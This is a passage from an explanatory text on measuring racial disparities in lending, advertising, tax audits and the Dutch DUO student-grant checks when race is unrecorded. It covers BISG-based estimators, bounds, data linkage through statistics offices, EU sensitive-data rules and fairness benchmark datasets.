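In the example, the corrected share of Black people is 27.6% for the job advertisement and 33.1% for the neutral one. Both are well below 50% because only about a third of the audience is actually Black. The difference of 5.5 percentage points is again too large to be due to chance.

The correction worked in simulations, but nobody has yet shown that it works with real advertisements. It assumes the error rates are known exactly, so the test's results will look more certain than they should. The error rates must also match the audience, so rates measured in North Carolina may be wrong for Ohio.

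The proof also assumes that delivery depends on people's true race and is otherwise unrelated to BISG's errors. If the algorithm instead favours mostly white neighbourhoods, a white person in a mostly Black area is more likely to be mislabelled and less likely to see the job advertisement. This pattern, which also inflated the measured insurance gap, could make the skew look larger than it is. Imana and colleagues defend their assumption by noting that Meta uses detailed data about each user's behaviour to decide delivery, and that this data probably follows race more closely than BISG does. Meta's public descriptions of its own BISG-based system don't make clear whether it corrects for these errors.

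## What can be concluded when race is never observed

Thresholding and weighting each give an auditor a single estimate of the disparity, with no indication of how wrong it is. Kallus and colleagues showed that a better calculation can't solve this problem. They considered an auditor with two separate files. One contains decisions, surnames and addresses, but not race. The other, usually built from census tables, contains the racial mix for each surname and address, but no decisions. Except in extreme cases, many different disparities fit both files exactly, however large the files are.

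The second cell of the lending example, applicants in Area 1 without a typical B surname, shows why:

| | Group B | Group A | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | ? | ? | 20 |
| Refused | ? | ? | 10 |
| All | 12 | 18 | 30 |

The auditor knows the totals but none of the four entries inside. If 5 of the approved applicants belong to B, then 15 belong to A, and the lender refused 7 people from B and 3 from A. If 10 of the approved applicants belong to B, then 10 belong to A, and the lender refused 2 people from B and 8 from A. Both versions match every total. More data would make the totals more precise, but it wouldn't help the auditor choose between the versions. The entries are certain only if everyone in the cell belongs to one group or got the same decision, and the disparity is certain only if every cell is like that.

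### The range that fits the data

The totals do rule some answers out, as the area counts did. B can't have received more approvals in this cell than its 12 applicants, and A's 18 applicants leave at least 2 of the 20 approvals for B. For any cell:

Most approvals B can have = the smaller of B's applicants and all approvals

Fewest approvals B can have = all approvals − A's applicants, or 0 if that is negative

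| Cell | Group B | Group A | Approved | Fewest for B | Most for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1, typical B surname | 68 | 2 | 30 | 28 | 30 |
| Area 1, other surname | 12 | 18 | 20 | 2 | 12 |
| Area 2, typical B surname | 14 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Area 2, other surname | 6 | 79 | 62 | 0 | 6 |
| All | 100 | 100 | 120 | 37 | 56 |

If B got 37 approvals, A got 83, and the gap is 37% − 83% = −46 points

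If B got 56 approvals, A got 64, and the gap is 56% − 64% = −8 points

With area counts alone, the difference in approval rates could be anywhere from −60 to +20. Adding surnames halves the width of this range and establishes that B has the lower approval rate, however the lender divided the approvals within each cell. Kallus and colleagues proved that bounds calculated this way are the tightest possible without further assumptions.

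The sign of the gap still depends on the group counts, which in a real audit come from BISG. A simple sensitivity analysis finds how wrong those counts would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose the last cell really contains 16 members of B instead of 6, and the other cells are correct. B then has 110 applicants and could have received 66 approvals, or 60%. A would have 54 approvals among 90 applicants, also 60%, so the gap could be zero. The conclusion therefore holds unless B's true share of that cell is at least 19%, compared with the 7% BISG estimated. An error that large is plausible if many members of B have surnames that BISG treats as typical of A.

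With real data, the range of possible gaps can be too wide to be much use. Kallus and colleagues predicted the race of applicants in 14,903 American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, using county, income or both. The lenders had recorded race, so the researchers could check the results. Every range contained the true gap in approval rates, but none ruled out a gap of zero. Adding income to county barely helped. The data had no surnames, so the researchers couldn't use BISG, which might well have given narrower ranges.

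Their other test was more conclusive because the proxies were stronger. It concerned an algorithm that recommends a high or low dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, for 4,891 patients. Certain genetic variants predict both a patient's race and the dose the patient needs. Using these variants as proxies, the researchers could conclude that, among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm was less likely to recommend one to Asian patients than to others. They couldn't tell whether the algorithm did better for white or Black patients.

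### Assumptions that give a single number

To get from a range to one number, the auditor has to assume something about the missing entries. Weighting assumes that race makes no difference to the outcome among people with the same surname and address. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method called Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), which instead assumes that surname makes no difference to the outcome among people who share the same race, place and any other recorded characteristics.

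Under BIRDiE's assumption, group B has one approval rate, b, throughout Area 1, and group A has another, a. The two surname cells then give two equations:

68b + 2a = 30

12b + 18a = 20

The solution is b = 41.7% and a = 83.3%. The same calculation for Area 2 gives b = 51.8% and a = 74.5%. Across both areas, the approval rates are 43.7% for B and 76.3% for A, a gap of about −33 points, compared with the weighted estimate of −22.

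Real data has thousands of surnames, which helps, because each surname adds an equation while the number of unknown rates stays the same. The equations won't agree exactly, though, and solving them directly can produce rates below 0% or above 100%. BIRDiE therefore fits a statistical model that keeps the rates within those limits. It starts with the BISG probabilities and a guess at each group's approval rate, and then repeats two steps until the numbers settle:

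1. It updates each person's race probabilities using the decision. With the Area 1 rates above, an approved applicant in the second cell has a 25% chance of belonging to B, down from 40%, because the lender approves B less often.
2. It recalculates each group's approval rate from the updated probabilities.

The auditor can let the rates differ freely between areas, force them to be the same everywhere, or compromise by also using data from other areas to estimate the rates in areas with few people.

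The two assumptions describe different lenders:

| Within each area, the lender | True gap | Weighting | BIRDiE's assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats people with the same type of surname alike, whatever their group | −22 | −22 | −33 |
| Treats members of the same group alike, whatever their surname | −33 | −22 | −33 |

The approvals in the four cells are identical in both rows, so the auditor has to choose using knowledge of how the decisions were made.

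Weighting is hard to justify for party registration because it assumes that white and Black voters named Smith in the same area are equally likely to register as Democrats, which is clearly false in North Carolina. The true gap between Black and white voters there was 54.6 points. The most popular way of using BISG probabilities gave an estimate of 24.1, while McCartan and colleagues' preferred version of BIRDiE gave 48.5. BIRDiE's assumption is much easier to believe because it only requires white voters named Smith and white voters named Thomas to have similar politics.

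If a hiring manager marks down applicants with certain surnames, surname affects the result directly, and BIRDiE wrongly attributes some of that effect to race. Weighting would be correct if the manager saw only names and addresses and the race predictions used both. An AI system that reads whole résumés could respond to names and to much else that differs by race, in which case neither method's assumption would hold.

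BIRDiE also has trouble with broad racial categories. Gupta and Kim are both usually Asian surnames, but people of Indian and Korean descent may differ in income. McCartan and colleagues offer a correction that uses information on how names map to more specific groups. They argue that even without this correction, taking race into account removes much of the link between surname and outcome. Chasalow and colleagues also think BIRDiE's assumption is often more credible than weighting's, and they used BIRDiE to test their own race predictions. I expect its assumption is also more credible for most lenders' credit decisions, but nobody can verify that from a lender's file alone.

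### A simpler estimator for credit approval

In November 2025, Fisher and colleagues proposed a version that a lender's compliance staff could run with ordinary software. They regress the approval decision, coded as 1 or 0, directly on the BISG probabilities. In the lending example, this gives a gap of about −32 points. It requires a stronger assumption than BIRDiE does, because each group's approval rate must also be the same everywhere.

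This assumption is doubtful in lending, since house prices and incomes vary by area. Fisher and colleagues simulated a violation by raising or lowering approval rates in one of five areas. Once the change reached about 30 percentage points, the regression was less accurate than thresholding or weighting. Their fallback is to predict race from surname alone, which removes place from the assumption. The estimates then vary more by chance, because surnames alone distinguish the groups less well.

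They also tried to correct the mismatch between residents and loan applicants in their Los Angeles mortgage data. They took the area's racial mix within each income band from the American Community Survey and weighted the bands to match the applicants' incomes. This reduced the assumed Hispanic share to 26%, still above the true 17%, and raised the white share from 28% to 42%, about right. With this adjustment, the regression's typical error in the ratio of Black to white approval rates was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 10.6 for ordinary weighting.

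The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. The invented surnames satisfy the assumption by design, and real ones may not. The regression was also more accurate with the adjusted proportions than with the applicants' true racial mix, so some of its errors must have cancelled out.

### Joining a lender's data to census tables

Auditors don't always have names and addresses. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) considers a bank that knows its applicants' savings and occupations, and a census table that shows occupation by ethnicity. Occupation is the only variable the two sources share. The bank can use its own AI model to find the chance of approval for every combination of savings and occupation, but it doesn't know how savings differ by ethnicity among people with the same occupation.

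The method, published in August 2025, calculates the disparity in many possible populations. If savings, occupation and ethnicity each have two values, there are eight combinations, and the auditor needs the share of people in each. The bank's data and the census table provide enough equations to leave only two of the eight shares free. The method tries 100 values for each of these two, which gives up to 10,000 possible populations, and calculates the disparity in each. The smallest and largest results are the bounds on the disparity.

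In 25,000 simulated audits, the bounds on the gap in approval rates always contained the true gap, but they were 57 percentage points apart on average. Ramineni and colleagues also suggest using the average of the possible values as an estimate. Its mean error across the simulations was close to zero, mainly because large errors in both directions cancelled out. The errors had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so the average isn't a safe substitute for the range in any one audit.

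Even a wide range can be enough to answer a practical question. In a test on a standard dataset of American incomes, every possible ratio of the two sexes' rates of favourable predictions was below 0.8, the threshold below which American employment regulators see a possible sign of discrimination. The test used only three binary variables. Each additional binary variable doubles the number of combinations, so the method would need a more efficient search before an auditor could use it on a normal credit model, let alone one with several ethnic groups.

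### Racial disparities in tax audits

The largest application of these ideas concerns tax audits. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses software to help choose which tax returns to check, and it doesn't record taxpayers' race. In 2021 President Biden ordered federal agencies to assess whether their programmes were racially equitable. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2023), this order led Treasury economists to work with Stanford researchers on tax audits.

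Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) analysed about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS had audited 780,627 in its normal operations. They used BIFSG, with census block groups as the geographic unit, to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black. Their study, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, was published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025.

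The bounds that Kallus and colleagues derived were of little use here because tax audits are rare. Suppose 120 of 1,000 taxpayers in a cell are Black and the IRS audits 5 of the 1,000. All 5 could be Black, or none of them, so the bounds don't show which group has the higher audit rate.

Elzayn and colleagues got a much narrower range by calculating two estimates whose errors they could describe. One was the weighted estimate. The other was the slope from a regression of audits on the probability of being Black, the same kind of calculation that Fisher and colleagues later proposed for credit. In large samples, with accurate race probabilities:

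Weighted gap = true gap − C₁ ÷ (variance of actual race)

Regression gap = true gap + C₂ ÷ (variance of predicted probability)

C₁ is the average covariance between audits and actual race among people with the same predicted probability. It is positive if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others whose names and addresses suggest the same chance of being Black. C₂ is the average covariance between audits and predicted probability among people of the same race. It is positive if, for example, the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often when their names and addresses are more typical of Black Americans. If both are positive, the weighted estimate is too small and the regression estimate is too large, so the true disparity lies between them. It also lies between them if both are negative, but then the weighted estimate is the upper bound and the regression estimate the lower.

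In the lending example, these estimates are −22 and −32. But two of the ways the lender could have divided the approvals give true gaps of −14 and −34, both outside this narrower range. C₁ and C₂ have different signs in those cases, so an auditor who uses this method needs evidence about their signs.

To get that evidence, the researchers matched tax returns to about 2.5 million North Carolina voter records, most of which include self-reported race. Both covariances were positive among all taxpayers and among those claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers. Among people who did not claim the credit, the sign of C₂ was unclear, and the true gap in North Carolina was slightly larger than the regression estimate, so the upper bound is less reliable for that group.

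| Taxpayers | Overall audit rate | Gap, weighted | Gap, regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.53% | 0.81 points | 1.34 points |
| Claimed the EITC | 1.44% | 1.95 points | 2.89 points |
| Did not claim it | 0.31% | 0.10 points | 0.18 points |

The IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The weighted estimate, at the low end of that range, puts the rates at 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others. Similar disparities appeared in four other tax years between 2010 and 2018, and when race was predicted from address alone.

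Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often, and the IRS audits claimants more often, but this accounted for only about a fifth of the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers. Differences in audit rates between Black and other EITC claimants accounted for 70% to 73%. These shares change considerably with the method of dividing up the gap, though differences among claimants remain important under every method the researchers tried.

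### The selection algorithm and the agency's response

An automated programme that uses rules and risk scores selected about three-quarters of the audited EITC returns. The programme does not use race as an input, so Elzayn and colleagues considered deliberate unequal treatment unlikely. The amount of unpaid tax did not explain the disparity either, because the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts.

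They then simulated other selection algorithms with data from nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers. They needed random audits because the IRS otherwise learns about underreporting only on returns it has already chosen to check. An algorithm designed to find wrongly claimed credits, the publicly stated aim of the IRS's main programme for EITC returns, selected Black claimants more often than others. One designed to find the most unpaid tax in total selected them less often.

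The difference comes from the kinds of errors people make. The claimants who owe the most tend to have undeclared business income and are disproportionately not Black. Black claimants' returns more often seem to break the rules on which children a taxpayer may claim. An algorithm designed to find only wrongly claimed credits gives too little weight to undeclared income. The researchers also found signs that the prediction model itself adds to the disparity, but the real model's details are confidential.

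Choosing returns by total unpaid tax would recover more money from the same number of audits, but each audit would cost more because checking business income takes more work than asking by mail for proof that a child lives with the taxpayer. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* puts the average audit of an EITC recipient at five hours, far less than an audit of a very rich taxpayer takes.

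The IRS largely accepted the finding. In May 2023 its commissioner, Daniel Werfel, wrote to the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's own initial research supported the conclusion that it may audit Black taxpayers at higher rates. That September he announced that the IRS would substantially reduce postal audits focused on the EITC and certain other credits.

### What a small sample with known race adds

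Asking a few well-chosen people for their race can narrow a range considerably. In the lending example, more than half of the uncertainty comes from the second cell, where B could have from 2 to 12 approvals. Suppose the auditor asks the 20 approved applicants in that cell and finds that 5 belong to B. B's total must then be between 40 and 49 approvals, and the gap must be between −40 and −22 points. Asking 10% of the applicants has narrowed the range from 38 points to 18. Asking people in the first cell would hardly have helped, because B's approvals there could vary only from 28 to 30.

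This calculation assumes that all 20 people answer. If those who fear discrimination refuse, the answers may misrepresent the cell, and the new range may not contain the true value. Collecting the answers also costs money and creates a file of sensitive data. In American consumer lending, the auditor first needs a legal exception to the ban on asking about race.

With a large enough random sample, the auditor could skip the proxies and compare the groups directly. For approval rates of around 50% and 70%, a sample of 400 people split evenly between the groups would estimate the gap to within about nine percentage points. Rare outcomes require far larger samples. Based on the weighted estimate, a random sample of 10,000 taxpayers would include only about 15 Black taxpayers whom the IRS had audited.

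The tax study shows how to combine the two approaches. The researchers used inferred probabilities to estimate disparities for the whole country, and the North Carolina records to determine which way each estimate errs. Those records can also correct the probabilities themselves, for instance if BIFSG gives people a 30% chance of being Black when 35% of them are. The main weaknesses are that voters in one state may differ from taxpayers elsewhere and that only 47% of the records had a unique match. The researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the national population and got similar results with voter records from six other states, which makes a serious error less likely. Treasury economists had to do the matching in a separate, secure environment because it required the names and addresses on tax returns.

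## Linking decisions to official records through a trusted body

Treasury economists could match tax returns to voter records because they had lawful access to both. A statistics office can do something similar for a whole country. The organisation under audit sends the office a file of decisions. The office looks up each person's group in records it already holds, so nobody has to infer it from a surname or address, and then sends the auditor a table of totals.

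### From a file of decisions to a table of totals

The office first needs legal authority to hold the group data and to use it for this purpose. Statistics Netherlands (CBS) receives population-register data under a formal decision, which the government's identity-data agency amended in July 2025 (Rijksdienst voor Identiteitsgegevens, 2025). CBS makes its anonymised individual records available for statistical and scientific research under certain conditions, according to *Documentatie studiebeursjaarbedragtab*, its guide to the file on people with student finance. The audited organisation also needs a legal basis for handing over its decisions.

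The two files then need a matching key, ideally a national identity number. Without one, the office has to compare names, dates of birth and addresses, and it will miss people who have moved or whose names are spelled differently in the two files.

The office matches the records inside its own secure environment and counts how many people in each group received each decision. It removes figures that could identify someone before releasing the results. If a table showed a single student from outside Europe on a small course, classmates could work out who it was and what the agency had decided. For the student-grant audit described below, Statistics Netherlands rounded counts to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people.

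The last step is publishing the results. CBS's *Jaarverslag 2022* describes a general rule that the office releases its aggregate statistics to everyone at the same time, whoever paid for them. An agency that commissions a table therefore can't keep unfavorable results private for long.

Neither the auditor nor the organisation under audit ever sees a person's decision and group together, even in a record without a name. If the organisation could see them, it might use the group data in later decisions.

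### The Dutch student-grant checks

The Netherlands pays a grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023, its Executive Agency for Education (DUO) used a risk score to look for students who claimed the grant but lived at home. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple set of rules with three inputs: type of education, age, and distance from the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents got higher scores. Scores ranged from 0 to 180, and 60 or more meant high risk. DUO staff then went through the students in order of score and chose whom to investigate, usually with a home visit.

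DUO kept no record of students' migration background. The first evidence of a disparity came from journalists at the broadcaster NOS and the news website Investico, who spoke to 32 lawyers in 2023. DutchNews (2024) reports that 97% of the lawyers' 376 cases involved students from ethnic minorities, but students who hire a lawyer may differ from those who don't. The consultancy PwC then compared the checks with migration statistics for postcodes. Those statistics alone couldn't show with certainty that DUO had treated similar cases the same way, but PwC concluded overall that DUO had indirectly discriminated.

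In May 2024, Statistics Netherlands supplied the missing figures to DUO and to Algorithm Audit, a foundation that tests algorithms for bias. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) covers all 248,649 students who received the grant on 1 February 2014 and all 50,233 who received it on the same date in 2019, as well as two random samples and the students who filed objections in four different years. The foundation requested totals for 1,401 groups of students, such as 19- and 20-year-olds at university or high-risk students whom DUO had selected for a check. For each group, Statistics Netherlands counted students born outside Europe, students with a parent born outside Europe, the same two categories for European countries other than the Netherlands, and students of Dutch origin. "Non-European background" combines the first two categories.

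| Stage in 2014 | Students | Share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Rated high risk | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Selected for a check | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Visited, no misuse found | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| Visited, misuse found | 1,240 | 86.3% |

The risk score rated about 28% of students with a non-European background as high risk, twice the rate for students of Dutch origin. Staff then selected roughly 3% of the first group and 0.5% of the second, a ratio of 6.2. (The breakdown by risk category adds up to about 3,180 selected students instead of 2,810, probably because some visits never took place.) Students with a non-European background were also 3.0 times as likely to get a visit that found nothing wrong.

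An audit of the algorithm alone would have missed most of this disparity. Even among students rated high risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. The cause may lie in their instructions, such as the one excluding student houses from visits, but Algorithm Audit did not investigate this.

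The tables show more fully how the score contributed to the disparity. In 2014, 63% of students at the lowest vocational levels had a non-European background, compared with 13% at universities. Students with a non-European background also more often lived close to their parents. They were older on average, and the rules gave older students lower scores, but this wasn't enough to cancel the other two effects.

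Group totals are enough for an exact result because everyone with the same education, age band and distance band got the same score, which meets Chen and colleagues' condition for an error-free weighted estimate. Staff choices don't meet this condition because staff also considered factors such as floor area per resident, so the statistics office had to count the selected students directly.

Inspectors found misuse in about 60% of visits to students with a non-European background (1,070 of 1,784) and about 17% of visits to everyone else (170 of 1,026). Algorithm Audit attributes the high number of findings in the first group largely to excessive checking. More checks would produce more findings, but they don't explain the higher rate per visit. Students in that group may have broken the rules more often, or inspectors may have been quicker to rule against them. DUO had also checked a random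 sample of students, which could have helped settle the question, but the sample was too small.

Some of the findings were wrong. Students won one in four of the court cases over reclaimed grants, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*.

### Apology, compensation and a court ruling

The education minister and DUO's director-general apologised for indirect discrimination on 1 March 2024, two months before the linked figures arrived. The problem was therefore already known, but the linked figures replaced earlier evidence that Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) describes as based on surnames and estimates. The minister had already withdrawn the risk profiles and told DUO to choose students at random. The government later announced a €61 million compensation plan.

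In October 2024, a Dutch court ruled that evidence from a discriminatory checking process was invalid, according to the project timeline *DUO CUB*. The next month, the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as DataGuidance's *Netherlands* reports. The authority saw no objective justification for the distinctions DUO had drawn between students, according to PrivacyWeb's *DUO discrimineerde met risicoscore fraudeaanpak*. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) calls the profiling racial discrimination, a stronger charge than the government's "indirect discrimination".

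In 2026, a Dutch state commission on discrimination cited the DUO case when it advised public bodies to stop using data-driven profiling altogether, according to Cursor's *State Commission*.

Holstege and colleagues used the linked figures to test whether an auditor could have found the problem without any group data. Their software repeatedly splits people into clusters to find ones that the algorithm treats differently. It found three in the 2014 data. In the worst-treated cluster, 50% of students had a high-risk rating, compared with 19% and 3% in the others. The totals from Statistics Netherlands imply that about 41% of students in that cluster had a non-European background, compared with 17% and 10% in the others. This result is encouraging, but the software searched only three inputs, which were the same three that the algorithm's rules used. The software can suggest which students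 to look at, but someone still has to find out their backgrounds.

### People without a matching record

The people the office can't match are rarely a random sample. Recent immigrants and people without a fixed address are more likely to be missing from a register. The American tax study had a similar weakness, because more than half of its voter records had no unique match.

The DUO data shows that a gap in the records can matter a lot, although this gap was in the algorithm's inputs and not in the match. The algorithm gave no risk rating to students whose parents had no known address. In 2019 this applied to 11,260 of about 50,000 students. Roughly 71% of those without a rating had a non-European background, partly because the authorities often don't know who a refugee's parents are.

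| Students rated high risk, 2019 | Non-European background | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Counting all students | 29% | 30% |
| Counting only students with a rating | 48% | 34% |

These percentages are calculated from Algorithm Audit's totals. The first row suggests that the score treated the groups almost equally, while the second shows a gap of 14 percentage points. The first row better describes who was exposed to checks, because DUO checked hardly anyone without a rating. The second is a better test of the rules, because a missing address accidentally protected some students from checks. An auditor who dropped the incomplete records without saying so would have hidden the difference between the rows.

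### Questions that totals can't answer

Some fairness measures need more than a count of decisions. The true positive rate compares people who deserved the same result, so here it would require knowing which students really lived at home. DUO knew this, at best, for the 3,179 students it had investigated. Linking them to the population register adds their background but does not show whether the other 245,000 followed the rules.

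Auditors must also decide in advance which tables to request. If they later suspect that the size of a student's household explains the gap, they can't adjust for it unless the office counts again. They also can't use totals alone to test whether two similar individuals got different results.

A statistics office that may legally use its records only for research and statistics can't give a regulator a list of the people who suffered discrimination. The regulator can use a published total as evidence of a pattern, but must identify the individuals some other way.

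Even so, totals can be useful evidence in a legal dispute. In 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated the tax authority's fraud detection for childcare benefits. The institute couldn't query the model or see its inputs, so it used only confusion matrices, which compared the algorithm's past decisions between groups. Its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in proceedings against the government.

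### How restricted data changes an audit

*Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) tests what happens when auditors get totals or incomplete records. The researchers trained one model to predict whether people on parole in Georgia would reoffend and another, using American Community Survey records, to predict which low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance. They measured racial disparities before and after damaging the data in various ways. Each model had one version with a small disparity and one with a large disparity that they had created artificially.

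Totals remained useful after the researchers protected them with differential privacy, which adds random noise to each count. The privacy budget, ε, controls the amount of noise, which in this test averaged 1/ε in size. A count is therefore off by 2 people on average at ε = 0.5, and by 20 at ε = 0.05. An error of 20 hardly matters in a group of 5,000, but it can make a comparison between groups of 50 unreliable. With 1,000 people in the audit, the researchers needed a budget of about 0.5 for reliable results, while 0.05 could be enough with more than 5,000.

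Individual records can be less reliable than totals if they are incomplete:

- In small samples, chance can reverse the result. When the true gap was 7 percentage points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people pointed to the wrong group as disadvantaged. With 500 people, 25% did.
- If the auditor has to run the model on data with missing inputs, the result can change quickly. For the insurance model, removing the two or three least important inputs was enough to make the measurements unreliable.
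- Missing values in the disadvantaged group alone made small disparities look larger and large ones look smaller.
- Synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate real ones, consistently hid disparities. One popular generator suggested that the groups were equal whatever the truth.

Zaccour and colleagues define reliability strictly, as the share of estimates that fall inside the original 95% confidence interval. Many estimates missed that interval but still led the auditor to the right conclusion. The result on synthetic data is more serious because the error always favoured the organisation under audit.

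They recommend publishing noisy totals routinely, but not as a substitute for giving auditors individual records. I think the DUO case supports both parts of this advice, because totals were enough to establish the disparity and individual records would have helped explain it.

### Asking people, or asking their phones

Where no statistics office holds the right records, the simplest alternative is a survey. It lets people describe themselves and can cover characteristics that no register contains, such as sexual orientation. Some of the companies Andrus and colleagues studied had collected racial data this way, in user studies with paid participants who gave informed consent. But some people will refuse to answer, and the company itself has to hold the sensitive data.

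In 2023, the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation proposed data intermediaries, independent organisations to which people would give their demographic data. An intermediary would use the data to test companies' systems and return only the results. It could serve many companies, so people would have to provide their data only once. British regulators have suggested a related arrangement, in which companies share their algorithms with a third party that lets outside experts analyse them safely.

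An intermediary has to recruit people, though, while Statistics Netherlands already has records on nearly everyone. If only 2% of a lender's applicants have signed up, the audit covers only that 2%, who may not be typical. The intermediary would also need funding that doesn't depend on the companies it tests.

Federated statistics avoid a central file altogether. Each user's group stays on their phone, which calculates its own small contribution to the result and sends only that. The phone can also add noise before it sends anything. Suppose an auditor wants to know what share of the people who saw a job advertisement belong to group B. Each phone reports its user's true group with a probability of 75% and the opposite answer with a probability of 25%. If p is the true share, then:

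Share of reports saying B = 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

If 40% of the reports are B, p must be 30%. A single report reveals little about its sender, because it might be false. The estimate is also less precise, because halving the effect of p doubles the sampling error.

This could suit a social media platform, which delivers its decisions to phones anyway. It wouldn't have helped with DUO's home visits. Users would still have to enter which group they belong to on their phones, and an outside auditor would have to check that the software does what the company says it does.

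### European rules on sensitive data

The GDPR gives special protection to data on race, ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act created an exception. Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, could process such data where "strictly necessary" for detecting and correcting bias. They had to show that other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. They also had to keep the data from other parties and delete it after correcting the bias.

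The requirement to consider synthetic data looks easy to satisfy if Zaccour and colleagues are right that such data hides disparities. The ban on sharing protects people's privacy but is more awkward, because a company relying on the exception couldn't simply pass its sensitive data to an outside auditor.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that would open the exception to providers and deployers (the organisations that use AI systems) of all AI systems and models. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies responded in January 2026 that processing under the exception should remain strictly necessary and clearly limited in scope. The European Parliament adopted the final text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, according to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), and it took effect on 27 July.

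The exception now has its own Article 4a, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes as a legal basis for exceptional use. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* lists the extended legal basis among the changes that affect both providers and deployers. *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the negotiators kept the strict-necessity test for high-risk systems. ICTRecht's *The Digital Omnibus for AI is here* calls the result an expansion with safeguards, while *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, includes the handling of sensitive data among the protections that the package "weakens or complicates".

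Article 4a permits a Dutch company to process sensitive data to test for ethnic bias, but it doesn't provide the data. The company still has to ask people their ethnicity or find someone who already has that information.

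## Census records as test data for fairness methods

Researchers who develop methods for making AI systems fairer can easily get group data by downloading anonymised survey records from the US Census Bureau, which include each person's race and sex. They train a model on some of the records and test it on the rest. This differs from auditing, although the two are often confused. The records supply the group A and an outcome Y, such as income, but the decision Ŷ comes from a model that the researcher has just trained and that no lender or agency has used.

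### The Adult dataset

The best-known set of census records for testing fairness methods is Adult. It has 48,842 rows and 14 features, including age, education and occupation, according to its page in the University of California, Irvine's machine learning repository (*Adult*, 1996). The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Adult is still the most used dataset in fairness research. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counts 48 uses of it, against 37 for the next most used dataset.

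UCI lists the source of the Adult dataset as the "1994 Census database", but the United States held no census that year. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues traced the data to a yearly supplement to the Current Population Survey. Adult records only whether a person's income is above $50,000, but the original records give exact incomes. The researchers rebuilt the dataset from those records so they could move the threshold and see how the results changed.

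The $50,000 threshold turned out to be a strange choice, since the median income in 1994 was $26,000. About 24% of people earned more than $50,000, but only 12% of Black people and 11% of women did. A model that predicts "below $50,000" for everybody is therefore correct for 88% of Black people and 89% of women, but only 76% of people overall. A standard model trained on Adult was 85% accurate overall, 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women. Someone could easily take those figures as a sign that the model works best for groups that are usually disadvantaged.

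Even a model that predicted every income correctly would make the favourable prediction for about 24% of all people and 12% of Black people. The gap would come entirely from what people earned in 1994.

Ding and colleagues tried income thresholds from $6,000 to about $70,000 with three common methods of equalising selection rates. Equalising the rates reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000. With one of the methods, the gap in true positive rates grew steadily as the threshold rose. At the highest thresholds, so few people counted as high earners that the true positive rates were too imprecise to compare the methods. A researcher who tests a method only at $50,000 may underestimate how much it would reduce accuracy at a more typical income.

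### Folktables

Ding and colleagues' replacement for Adult is Folktables, a software package that builds prediction tasks from the public ACS records. It has five ready-made tasks, shown here with the 2018 data:

| Task | Prediction | Records | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer | Accuracy of the best model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Earns over $50,000 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
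| ACSPublicCoverage | Has public health insurance (low-income people under 65) | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| ACSMobility | Lived at the same address a year ago (young adults) | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| ACSEmployment | Has a job | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| ACSTravelTime | Commutes for over 20 minutes | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

Each task comes in 255 versions, one for every state and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018. Researchers can add later years themselves, although ACS releases were delayed in 2026.

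The results differed markedly between states. Setting a separate cut-off score for each racial group to equalize selection rates reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in some states and by nearly five in others. A model adjusted to have equal selection rates in one state often had unequal rates in another, and there was no reliable way to predict whether accuracy or the gap in selection rates would rise or fall.

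Time mattered less. A model trained on 2014 data was slightly less accurate on 2018 data, but its gap in selection rates hardly changed. The comparison covers only four years, none of which included a shock like the pandemic.

Accuracy after the adjustment also depended on whether researchers made it nationally or state by state. In the national data, the selection rate was 17.7 percentage points higher for white people than for Black people. Separate cut-offs nearly removed this gap and lowered accuracy from 81.7% to 79.2%. Training and adjusting a separate model in each state reduced the gap about as much, with an accuracy of 80.2%.

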